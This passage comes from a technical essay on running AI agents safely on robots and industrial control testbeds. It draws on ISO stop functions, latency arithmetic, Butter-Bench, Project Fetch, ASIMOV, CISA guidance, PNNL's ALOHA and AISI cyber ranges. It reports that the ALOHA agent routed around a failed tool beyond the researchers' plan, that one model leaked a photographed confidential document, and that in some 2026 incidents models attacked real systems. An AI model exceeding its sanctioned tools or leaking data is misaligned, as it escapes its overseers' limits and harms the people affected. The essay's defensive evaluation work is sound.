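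Whoever assembles the cell has to assess its risks, including those from misuse that they could reasonably foresee. They then choose safety functions to control those risks. IBF Solutions lists four from Part 2, each with a default performance level, which grades how reliably the function must work on a scale from a to e:

| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | c |
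| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that the protective devices are meant to control | d |
| Enabling function, required in some cells | Causes a protective stop, typically when a person lets go of a switch | d |
| Reduced speed | Keeps the robot at or below 250 millimetres a second | d |

Level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A designer may choose a different level but has to justify it with a fuller risk assessment.

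A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button, while a protective stop happens automatically, for example when someone crosses a light curtain. The emergency stop has the lower default level, probably because it is a backup that depends on someone reacting in time. An evaluator who relies only on a supervisor with a red button therefore has the backup but no automatic stop.

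The new edition also requires a normal stop for uses such as the end of a shift. This stop must not make the robot drop its load, and it is partly meant to discourage people from using the emergency stop for routine work. Evaluators would need a normal stop too, because they often end trials.

Some robots work beside people without a fence, and the standard limits the force and pressure of any contact between them. It distinguishes between trapping a person's hand and pushing an arm aside. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, and force limits matter most for broad or padded surfaces. Very weak robots belong to a new Class I, which has lighter requirements. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the standard now includes a test of the maximum force such a robot can exert.

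### When the model writes the task program

A model that sends its own commands is in effect writing the task program, which is part of the assessed application. Under Nelson Shea's definition, a new program could therefore mean a new application with new risks. Neither her account nor the public summary from ISO (2025) mentions a specific rule for software that changes the task while the robot is running. An evaluator would need to check the full standard before concluding that no such rule exists.

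Some protections still work when the program changes. A separate safety controller, for example, can hold the arm to 250 millimetres a second whatever commands the model sends. A contact limit is less reliable because it also depends on what the robot is holding. An arm that is safe to bump into with a padded gripper may not be safe once it has picked up a screwdriver. A risk assessment would have to cover the most dangerous tool and object within the robot's reach, since nobody can list every program the model might write.

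### How far away a person needs to be

A protective stop works only if the robot stops before the person reaches it. ISO 13855, which ISO revised in 2024, sets out how far from a hazard to place a sensor. In simplified form, the distance *S* is:

*S* = *K* × *T* + *A*

*K* is the speed at which the person approaches. The standard's usual figure for walking is 1.6 metres a second. *T* is the time from detection until the machine stops moving. *A* stands for the standard's allowances, such as the one for an arm that reaches past the sensor before the sensor responds.

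Suppose a scanner responds in 0.1 seconds, the robot then takes 0.4 seconds to stop, and the allowances come to 0.85 metres. These three numbers are illustrative, and a real design would use measured times and the standard's own allowances. The result is:

*S* = 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.85 = 1.65 metres

Now suppose the scanner sends its signal to a language model, which decides whether to stop the robot. *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how long eight models took to reply while steering a simulated robot through city streets. The models' averages ranged from 4.9 to 40.4 seconds per decision.

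| What triggers the stop | Time until the robot is still | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner connected to the safety controller | 0.5 seconds | 1.65 metres |
| Model with the fastest average reply | 5.4 seconds | About 9.5 metres |
| Model with the slowest average reply | 40.9 seconds | About 66 metres |

Few laboratories have 9.5 metres of clear space around a robot, and even that distance would be too short for the many replies that take longer than average. If the connection failed, no reply would arrive. The stop function therefore has to work without the model.

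The argument from speed will weaken as models get faster. A model that replied in half a second would add only 0.8 metres to the separation distance. The model would still have to meet the required performance level, and nobody has shown that a language model has dangerous failures less than once in a million hours.

Xu and colleagues also tested how slow replies affect safety. They ran the same 36 routes with the simulation paused while the model was deciding, and again with pedestrians and vehicles moving during that time. The models reached their destinations about equally often, in 91.3 percent of paused runs and 94.1 percent of real-time runs. But collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per run, and only 0.7 percent of the real-time runs were free of safety problems.

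Those collision counts may overstate the danger. The simulator can count one long contact several times, and about 84 percent of the real-time collisions happened while the model was still deciding. Many of these would have been pedestrians bumping into a robot that was waiting for its next command, which is less dangerous than a robot driving into them. But collisions during the robot's own actions nearly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.4 per run. By the time the model replied, the scene it had based its decision on had changed.

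More reasoning made results worse overall. At the highest effort settings, collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. Moving Claude Fable 5.1 from its default setting to the highest slightly increased its progress per decision, from 1.69 to 1.88 metres, but raised its average reply time from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. An evaluator who changes only the reasoning setting may therefore also change the physical risk.

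### Project Fetch

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment in which somebody had to stop a robot by hand. Eight Anthropic researchers, none of them robotics experts, formed two teams, and only one team could use Claude. Each team had to get a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with their own software and finally without human steering. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball autonomously.

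The team with Claude told its robot to walk forward at one metre a second for five seconds, but the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot headed towards the table, and the event's organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off before it damaged anything or hurt anyone.

Anthropic blames human arithmetic for the mistake, although Claude had written most of the control program. A filter that checked only speed and duration could have let the command through, because the danger came from the table's position. Someone also had to get within reach of the moving robot to intervene, which a protective stop is supposed to make unnecessary. A model monitoring the room would probably not have helped, because even at the fastest average reply time Xu and colleagues measured, the robot would have walked 4.9 metres before the reply arrived.

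In the sequel, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the programming tasks alone in three trials. It took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. The model still could not control the ball well enough to bring it back.

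A researcher connected the laptop to the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. To judge a command such as "walk forward for five seconds", the researcher would have to know how much clear floor was in front of the robot. The area also has to be safe before the session begins, because a model that connects to the robot within minutes leaves little time to notice a badly placed table. In 2025 the team without Claude had hours to do so, because it had still not connected to its robot by lunchtime.

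### Butter-Bench

In *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), the company Andon Labs tested models in an office with a smaller robot, the TurtleBot 4, which has wheels, a camera, a laser scanner and its own navigation software. The model chose from simple actions such as driving a set distance, turning, taking a photograph or sending a message. Each model attempted six tasks related to delivering butter, five times each.

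The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40 percent of its attempts. Three people who operated the robot through a web page, without knowing the office layout, averaged 95 percent. All six models date from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Some of the failures matter for safety. In one task, the person waiting for the butter had moved, and no model detected this. In another, the robot was supposed to wait for someone to confirm they had taken the butter, but Grok 4 sent it back to its charger six seconds after announcing its arrival. This is only a nuisance with butter, but a robot that wrongly assumes a person has taken hold of a hot flask could injure them.

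The robot also drove down stairs. It began to avoid them after the researchers told the model that the robot had wheels, but this didn't solve the problem. Once, the model tried to warn people about some stairs, moved closer to photograph them and drove over the edge. Andon Labs' post *LLM robots can't pass butter* reports that the robot "keeps driving off the stairs" when asked to clean the office. A barrier across the top would have stopped the robot whether or not the model recognised the stairs.

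In one task, Sharrock and colleagues limited each movement to four metres to test planning rather than for safety. The limit made the results harder to interpret because, after repeated failed attempts, the robot sometimes drifted close enough to the kitchen to finish the task. They judged Claude Opus 4.1's 60 percent success rate on this task to be mostly luck. Adding a safety limit may similarly change what an evaluation's score measures.

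A mobile robot can also cause harm without touching anyone. The researchers asked models to look at a colleague's desk, where a laptop showed a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a photograph of the document, perhaps without understanding what it was. GPT-5 refused to share the text but said where the open laptop was. A stop button doesn't prevent such leaks, so the evaluator also has to consider what the camera can see.

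### What safety benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether models recognise physical danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which is based on US hospital injury reports and robot safety rules. This version has 319 written scenarios, 287 short AI-generated videos and 164 generated images. In the images, the model must point to objects that a robot with stated limits can handle.

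Models can identify a danger and still choose an unsafe action. The three leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in 92.3 percent of the written scenarios on average. They did worse at judging what an action would do, with a best score of 74 percent. On the images, models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases, for example by choosing an object that was too heavy.

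The videos tested whether models could identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average, enough time for a person walking at 1.6 metres a second to cover 1.2 metres. This error doesn't include the time the model takes to reply, which could add to it in a live test.

In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a new version of the ASIMOV benchmark. It tests whether the model that plans a robot's work refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. On the same day, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reported that Google's planning model stopped a humanoid robot when someone was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear.

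Stopping early is useful because it may make the protective stop unnecessary. Resuming automatically is riskier because it depends on the model having seen everyone in the area. Google does not present the model as a substitute for conventional protection. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work. The company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that a similar stopping feature in its robot models is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Its earlier report, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), lists physical safety systems such as collision avoidance as a separate layer from the model's reasoning.

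Text and video benchmarks test only the model, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a stop command will reach the motors. They also leave out physical problems such as worn brakes, blocked cameras and slippery floors, as simulations often do. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing autonomous robots, makes the related point that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not certify the complete system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

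### A fixed arm and a mobile robot

ISO 10218 suits a fixed arm in a guarded cell much better than a robot dog in an office. Part 2 does not cover the mobility hazards of a robot mounted on a mobile platform, or the hazards that arise when the public has access. Other standards may apply, such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. Xu and colleagues drew on it to define collisions, but it is unclear whether a robot dog in an AI evaluation would count as a personal care robot.

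| | Fixed arm in a guarded cell | Mobile robot in a shared room |
|---|---|---|
| People nearby | The safeguards keep them out or detect them | Anyone may approach, including visitors |
| Separation distance | The designer works it out once for each fixed sensor | It changes with the robot's speed, load and floor |
| Protective stop | A door switch, scanner or light curtain triggers it | Sensors on the robot have to trigger it |
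| Emergency stop | People can press a button outside the cell | A button on the robot may be out of reach when someone needs it |
| Loss of power | Brakes can hold the arm in place | A robot with legs may fall over |
| What the assessor needs to predict | The program, tool and objects | Those, plus the route and everyone along it |

The separation distance grows when the robot is also moving. If the robot in the earlier example were walking towards the person at one metre a second, it would cover 0.1 metres before the scanner responded and about another 0.2 metres while braking steadily. This would raise the distance from 1.65 to about 1.95 metres, and a heavier load or a smoother floor would increase it further.

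Even for a fixed arm, the standard depends on someone being able to describe the work, because the supplier's manual has to state the cell's intended use and the limits of its movement. An evaluator often can't be that specific about what a model will do, and RoboHarm used deliberately hazardous instructions to test what the standard would call misuse. The ISO standard excludes medical robots but not laboratory automation. However, Part 2 doesn't cover the hazards of dangerous loads such as acids, so a laboratory cell could meet the standard and still expose staff to a spill.

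Evaluators can sometimes separate people from the robot even in a shared room. In Project Fetch, a barrier between the two teams would have protected the people at the table from the robot when the arithmetic error occurred, and the experiment did not require them to sit in its path. *Butter-Bench* could not keep people away entirely because its tasks included handing something to a person. A small, slow robot is much less likely to injure anyone if it makes a mistake during the handover.

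## Testing on industrial control testbeds

Mistakes in an industrial process can be harder to notice than a robot's, which are usually visible to anyone in the room. An agent can change one setting, and nothing may look wrong until a tank overflows several minutes later. Plant engineers have long dealt with such slow, hidden failures, and evaluators can use their methods when they let an agent run or attack equipment on a testbed.

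### A tank with a level limit

Suppose a pump fills an open tank two metres deep. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs a short program repeatedly. The controller starts the pump when the level falls below 1.2 metres and stops it at 1.6 metres. An operator screen shows the level, lets staff change the start and stop levels, and sounds an alarm at 1.7 metres. These numbers are illustrative.

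Suppose the sensor sticks at 1.4 metres while the pump is running. The controller's program only compares the reading with 1.6, so the pump stays on. The screen shows a normal level and the alarm stays silent. If the water rises six centimetres a minute, it reaches the rim less than seven minutes after passing the point where the pump should have stopped.

An independent safety system is separate equipment used only to bring the process to a safe state. For this tank, it could be a float switch at 1.8 metres that cuts power to the pump. It has to work even when the controller is wrong. Large plants use a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and shut-off devices.

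| Fault | Controller | Operator screen | Float switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level sensor sticks at 1.4 metres | Keeps the pump running | Shows a steady, normal level | Cuts the power at 1.8 metres |
| An agent raises the stopping level to 2.5 metres | Keeps the pump running | Shows a rising level, with an alarm unless the agent changed that too | Cuts the power at 1.8 metres |
| The controller freezes with the pump on | Does nothing | May keep showing the last reading | Cuts the power at 1.8 metres |
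| The pump's power switch jams on | Orders a stop, without effect | Shows a rising level and an alarm | Helps only if it cuts the power somewhere else |

The jammed power switch shows that a separate sensor is not enough. The safety system also needs its own way of stopping the pump.

A safety system prevents more overflows if its failures are independent of the controller's. Suppose the controller fails to stop the pump once in 1,000 fills, and the float switch fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If these failures are independent, the tank overflows once in 100,000 fills. But if the safety system used the controller's level sensor, and that sensor caused half of the controller's failures, the tank would overflow at least once in 2,000 fills.

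Those figures describe accidents, but an agent whose task is to overflow the tank deliberately causes controller errors, so the float switch has to stop an overflow every time an attack succeeds. Over 100 such attacks, a switch that fails one time in 100 has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once. An evaluator who plans many attack runs should therefore expect an overflow at some point, and a drain under the tank would greatly reduce the damage.

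Like any interlock, the safety system also has to be beyond the agent's reach, and a float on a wire meets that condition easily.

### Zones and controlled connections

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. It divides a site into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs, and conduits, which are controlled connections between zones. Part 3-2 requires office systems and control systems to be in separate zones. It also requires safety equipment to be separated from the rest, either physically or through the network's design. If an owner can't separate the safety equipment, the whole zone containing it counts as safety-related.

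On the tank testbed, the safety system, the pump's controller and the harness that carries the model's tool calls would each have their own zone. A single conduit would connect the harness to the controller and pass only commands within the test's scope. This is a fairly direct use of the standard, although it was not written with language models in mind.

In the United States, the usual reference is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This third revision of Special Publication 800-82 widened the guide's scope from industrial control systems to operational technology in general. It recommends dividing the network into segments, with a buffer network between the office and the plant so that traffic never passes directly between them.

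The guide also explains why ordinary computer security can be a poor fit for operational technology. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), a summary of the guide, points out that availability usually comes first in these systems. A company can unplug an infected laptop and deal with it later, but unplugging a controller may stop the water supply or leave a pump running with nothing controlling it.

NIST has started on a fourth revision of the guide, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) asked for suggestions by 23 February. Anyone who cites the guide should check which edition is current.

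### The 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is the closest thing to official advice on connecting language models to industrial equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 3 December 2025 with eight other agencies, representing seven countries in all. It is voluntary guidance for owners of critical infrastructure who want AI to help run a plant, so it offers little on agents assigned to attack one.

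The Purdue model arranges a plant's systems in levels. In a testbed with a tank, the sensor and pump are at level 0, the controller is at level 1 and the operator screen is at level 2. Level 3 covers the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. According to CISA, language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models work at lower levels. An evaluation that lets a language model run the pump puts the model several levels below where it usually works.

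The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because the models are unreliable and can make things up. That would rule out having a model decide when the tank's float switch should trip.

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, warning that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they suggest adding points where a person can step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a change of state or a reading from a different sensor. In the tank example, a second sensor would have exposed the stuck one. Operators also need to keep their manual skills, and the guidance suggests training them to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses.

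The tank fills slowly enough for an operator to intervene. When the alarm goes off at 1.7 metres, the operator has five minutes before the water reaches the rim.

The advice on failure is more specific:

- The plant should be able to go back to ordinary automation or manual control.
- Owners should set thresholds in advance for switching the AI off, for example when its performance drops too low.
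- Staff should keep a record of a known good state, so that they can tell when to restore the system from a backup.
- Existing safety and incident plans should cover the new ways in which the AI could fail, including how to bypass it.

An evaluator could adopt all of this with few changes. Going back to ordinary automation needs more care after an attack test, because the agent may have altered the controller program that runs it. If so, staff would have to reload a clean copy before switching back.

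The agencies' advice on connections is harder to follow. They prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no lasting way in. This works for a model that predicts when a pump will need repair, but not for one that controls the pump, because it has to send commands in. An evaluator can still use a one-way connection for the sensor log, which would give investigators a record the agent cannot edit.

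### Claude and the model water treatment plant

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, builds scale models of infrastructure, including a dam, a seaport and a freight railway, and operates them for CISA. According to PNNL, its water treatment model has real pumps, valves, tanks and sensors, with control equipment of the kind a typical US plant uses. Two treatment steps are imitations that use air instead of ozone and LEDs instead of ultraviolet lamps. The rest works well enough to reproduce a badly treated mixture or an overflowing tank.

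In summer 2025, PNNL's researchers used this platform to test ALOHA, an agent they had built on Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate cyberattacks from written descriptions so that defenders could check their protections against them. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that recreating the attack, which had more than 100 steps, took three hours. PNNL estimated that this usually takes multiple weeks, according to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*.

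That comparison is an expert judgement, since neither account describes timing a human team as it recreated the same attack. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*, one of the researchers similarly recalled that rebuilding a criminal group's leaked methods had once taken 20 to 30 days and now takes about an hour. The exact ratio may be off, but a timed comparison is unlikely to eliminate a difference this large. Claude Sonnet 4 is also well behind today's models.

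Neither Anthropic nor PNNL specifies whether the agent's attack changed a pump's speed or moved a valve. Anthropic calls the target both a "high-fidelity simulation" and a "cyber-physical model", and PNNL calls the exercise a simulated test. The platform does contain real pumps, but an attack of this kind can succeed by taking over a computer without changing how the pumps run.

Little has been published about isolation, either. PNNL says that ALOHA launches its rebuilt attacks in a "siloed, offline environment", but this describes the method in general, not the water plant run. Developers usually host models like Claude on remote servers, so an offline testbed would need a way to get the model's text in and out, and a reviewer would want to see that first. The accounts also leave out who supervised the run and how they would have stopped it.

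When a tool that the researchers had supplied failed during a run, the agent found another way to reach its goal. The project's leader, Loc Truong, told SIGNAL Media that the agent had "done something outside of what we originally planned". He was pleased, reasonably so given the project's purpose. But the incident means that the supplied tools set no firm limit on what the agent could do, so on a platform with working pumps the limits would have to come from the network and the equipment.

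Approving 100 steps by hand, at three minutes each, would have taken five hours, longer than the whole run. The approver would probably be more useful watching the water, within reach of a switch that cuts power to the pumps.

The project is a good precedent for using a scale model but a weak one for containing an agent on it. It may also be hard to repeat. Anthropic acknowledges that it needed PNNL's facility to do the work, and PNNL is one of only two national laboratories that manage these platforms.

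### Cooling Tower and Zero Energy

The UK AI Security Institute has tested agents on industrial systems without using any physical machinery. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

In an early round, AISI tested seven models on its two ranges, and none finished Cooling Tower. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had finished the other range, a company network, but not Cooling Tower. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 also failed to finish Cooling Tower. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish it, in three of 10 attempts.

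In the earlier failures, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of the range, and AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking operational technology. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* relays the same explanation for GPT-5.5. Because the models got stuck before reaching the controller, their scores were not evidence that an agent was safe to connect to a real pump.

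The May result came from an update to a model the institute had already tested, so a decision to give a model access to equipment should specify the exact version. With only three successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. AISI also points out that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise an agent for setting off alerts, so they were easier than many real networks.

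AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, seems to be an office network despite its industrial-sounding name. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as a more secure network with no deliberately planted way in. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, describes it as the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Neither description mentions industrial equipment, so the results are not evidence that the models can operate or damage any.

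GPT-6.2 Astra solved the UK cyber range in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, but the IT steps that stopped the best models in April still look like much less of an obstacle by December. Evaluators can no longer count on an ordinary office network to keep an agent on a testbed from reaching a plant on the other side of that network.

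### What simulated ranges and scale models can show

| | Simulated range | Physical scale model |
|---|---|---|
| Can reveal | Whether an agent can get through a network to a controller, and how often | Whether a changed setting overflows a tank, and whether staff and safety devices respond in time |
| Likely to miss | Physical effects that nobody programmed | Effects that depend on full size, and any process the model only imitates |
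| Can be damaged | Computers and data | Pumps, valves, electrics and the floor, and people can be hurt |
| Starting again | Restore a saved copy | Drain and refill the tanks, check the sensors and reload the controllers |

A simulated range is better for estimating how often an agent succeeds, because an evaluator can easily repeat the attack. It provides weak evidence about the attack's consequences, because it leaves out faults that nobody programmed, such as a sticking valve.

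A scale model includes the sticking valve but differs from the real plant in other ways. A tank ten times larger in every dimension holds 1,000 times as much water, so it takes ten times as long to fill even if the pump delivers 100 times the flow. Operators who fail to catch an overflow on the small tank might have plenty of time to catch it on the real one. PNNL's LEDs also can't show whether an attack on the disinfection system would leave microbes alive.

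A middle option is hardware in the loop, in which a real controller runs a simulated process. An agent can then put the controller into a dangerous state without causing a real spill. CISA and its partners recommend starting with simple tests on purpose-built infrastructure and moving to more realistic ones, including hardware in the loop, as the system matures. They say an owner should try the AI on a working plant only after "sufficient testing," which they do not define. Their advice concerns AI that is meant to help, and nothing in it supports testing an attacking agent on a plant that serves customers.

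### Why a testbed should not share a connection with a plant

A good testbed is informative because it uses the same kinds of controllers and software as a real plant. For the same reason, a command that works on the testbed may well work on the plant. If the two share a maintenance laptop, a password or a supplier's remote support service, an agent that overflows a small tank on the testbed could also overflow a large one at the plant.

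A simulated range needs as much care as one with physical equipment, because the agent on it is just as capable. In the incidents of 2026, models attacked real systems that they treated as part of an exercise. A simulated plant with a forgotten link to a real one would recreate those conditions and put physical machinery at risk.

Testbed operators have reason to want a connection to a real plant, because its data makes a simulation more accurate and a digital twin needs a steady supply of it. The one-way transfers that CISA and its partners recommend would supply this data, if the hardware or network design prevents anything from travelling back. A person could also carry the data across on a disk, which is slower but leaves no connection that people might forget is there.

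Even a one-way transfer discloses information. The agencies warn that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents stay valuable to attackers for a long time, and they advise against sharing sensitive data with models hosted by outside companies. An exact copy of a particular plant would expose much of that information to the model under test. A simulation of a typical plant would work just as well for most evaluations, and PNNL's water treatment model is already built that way.
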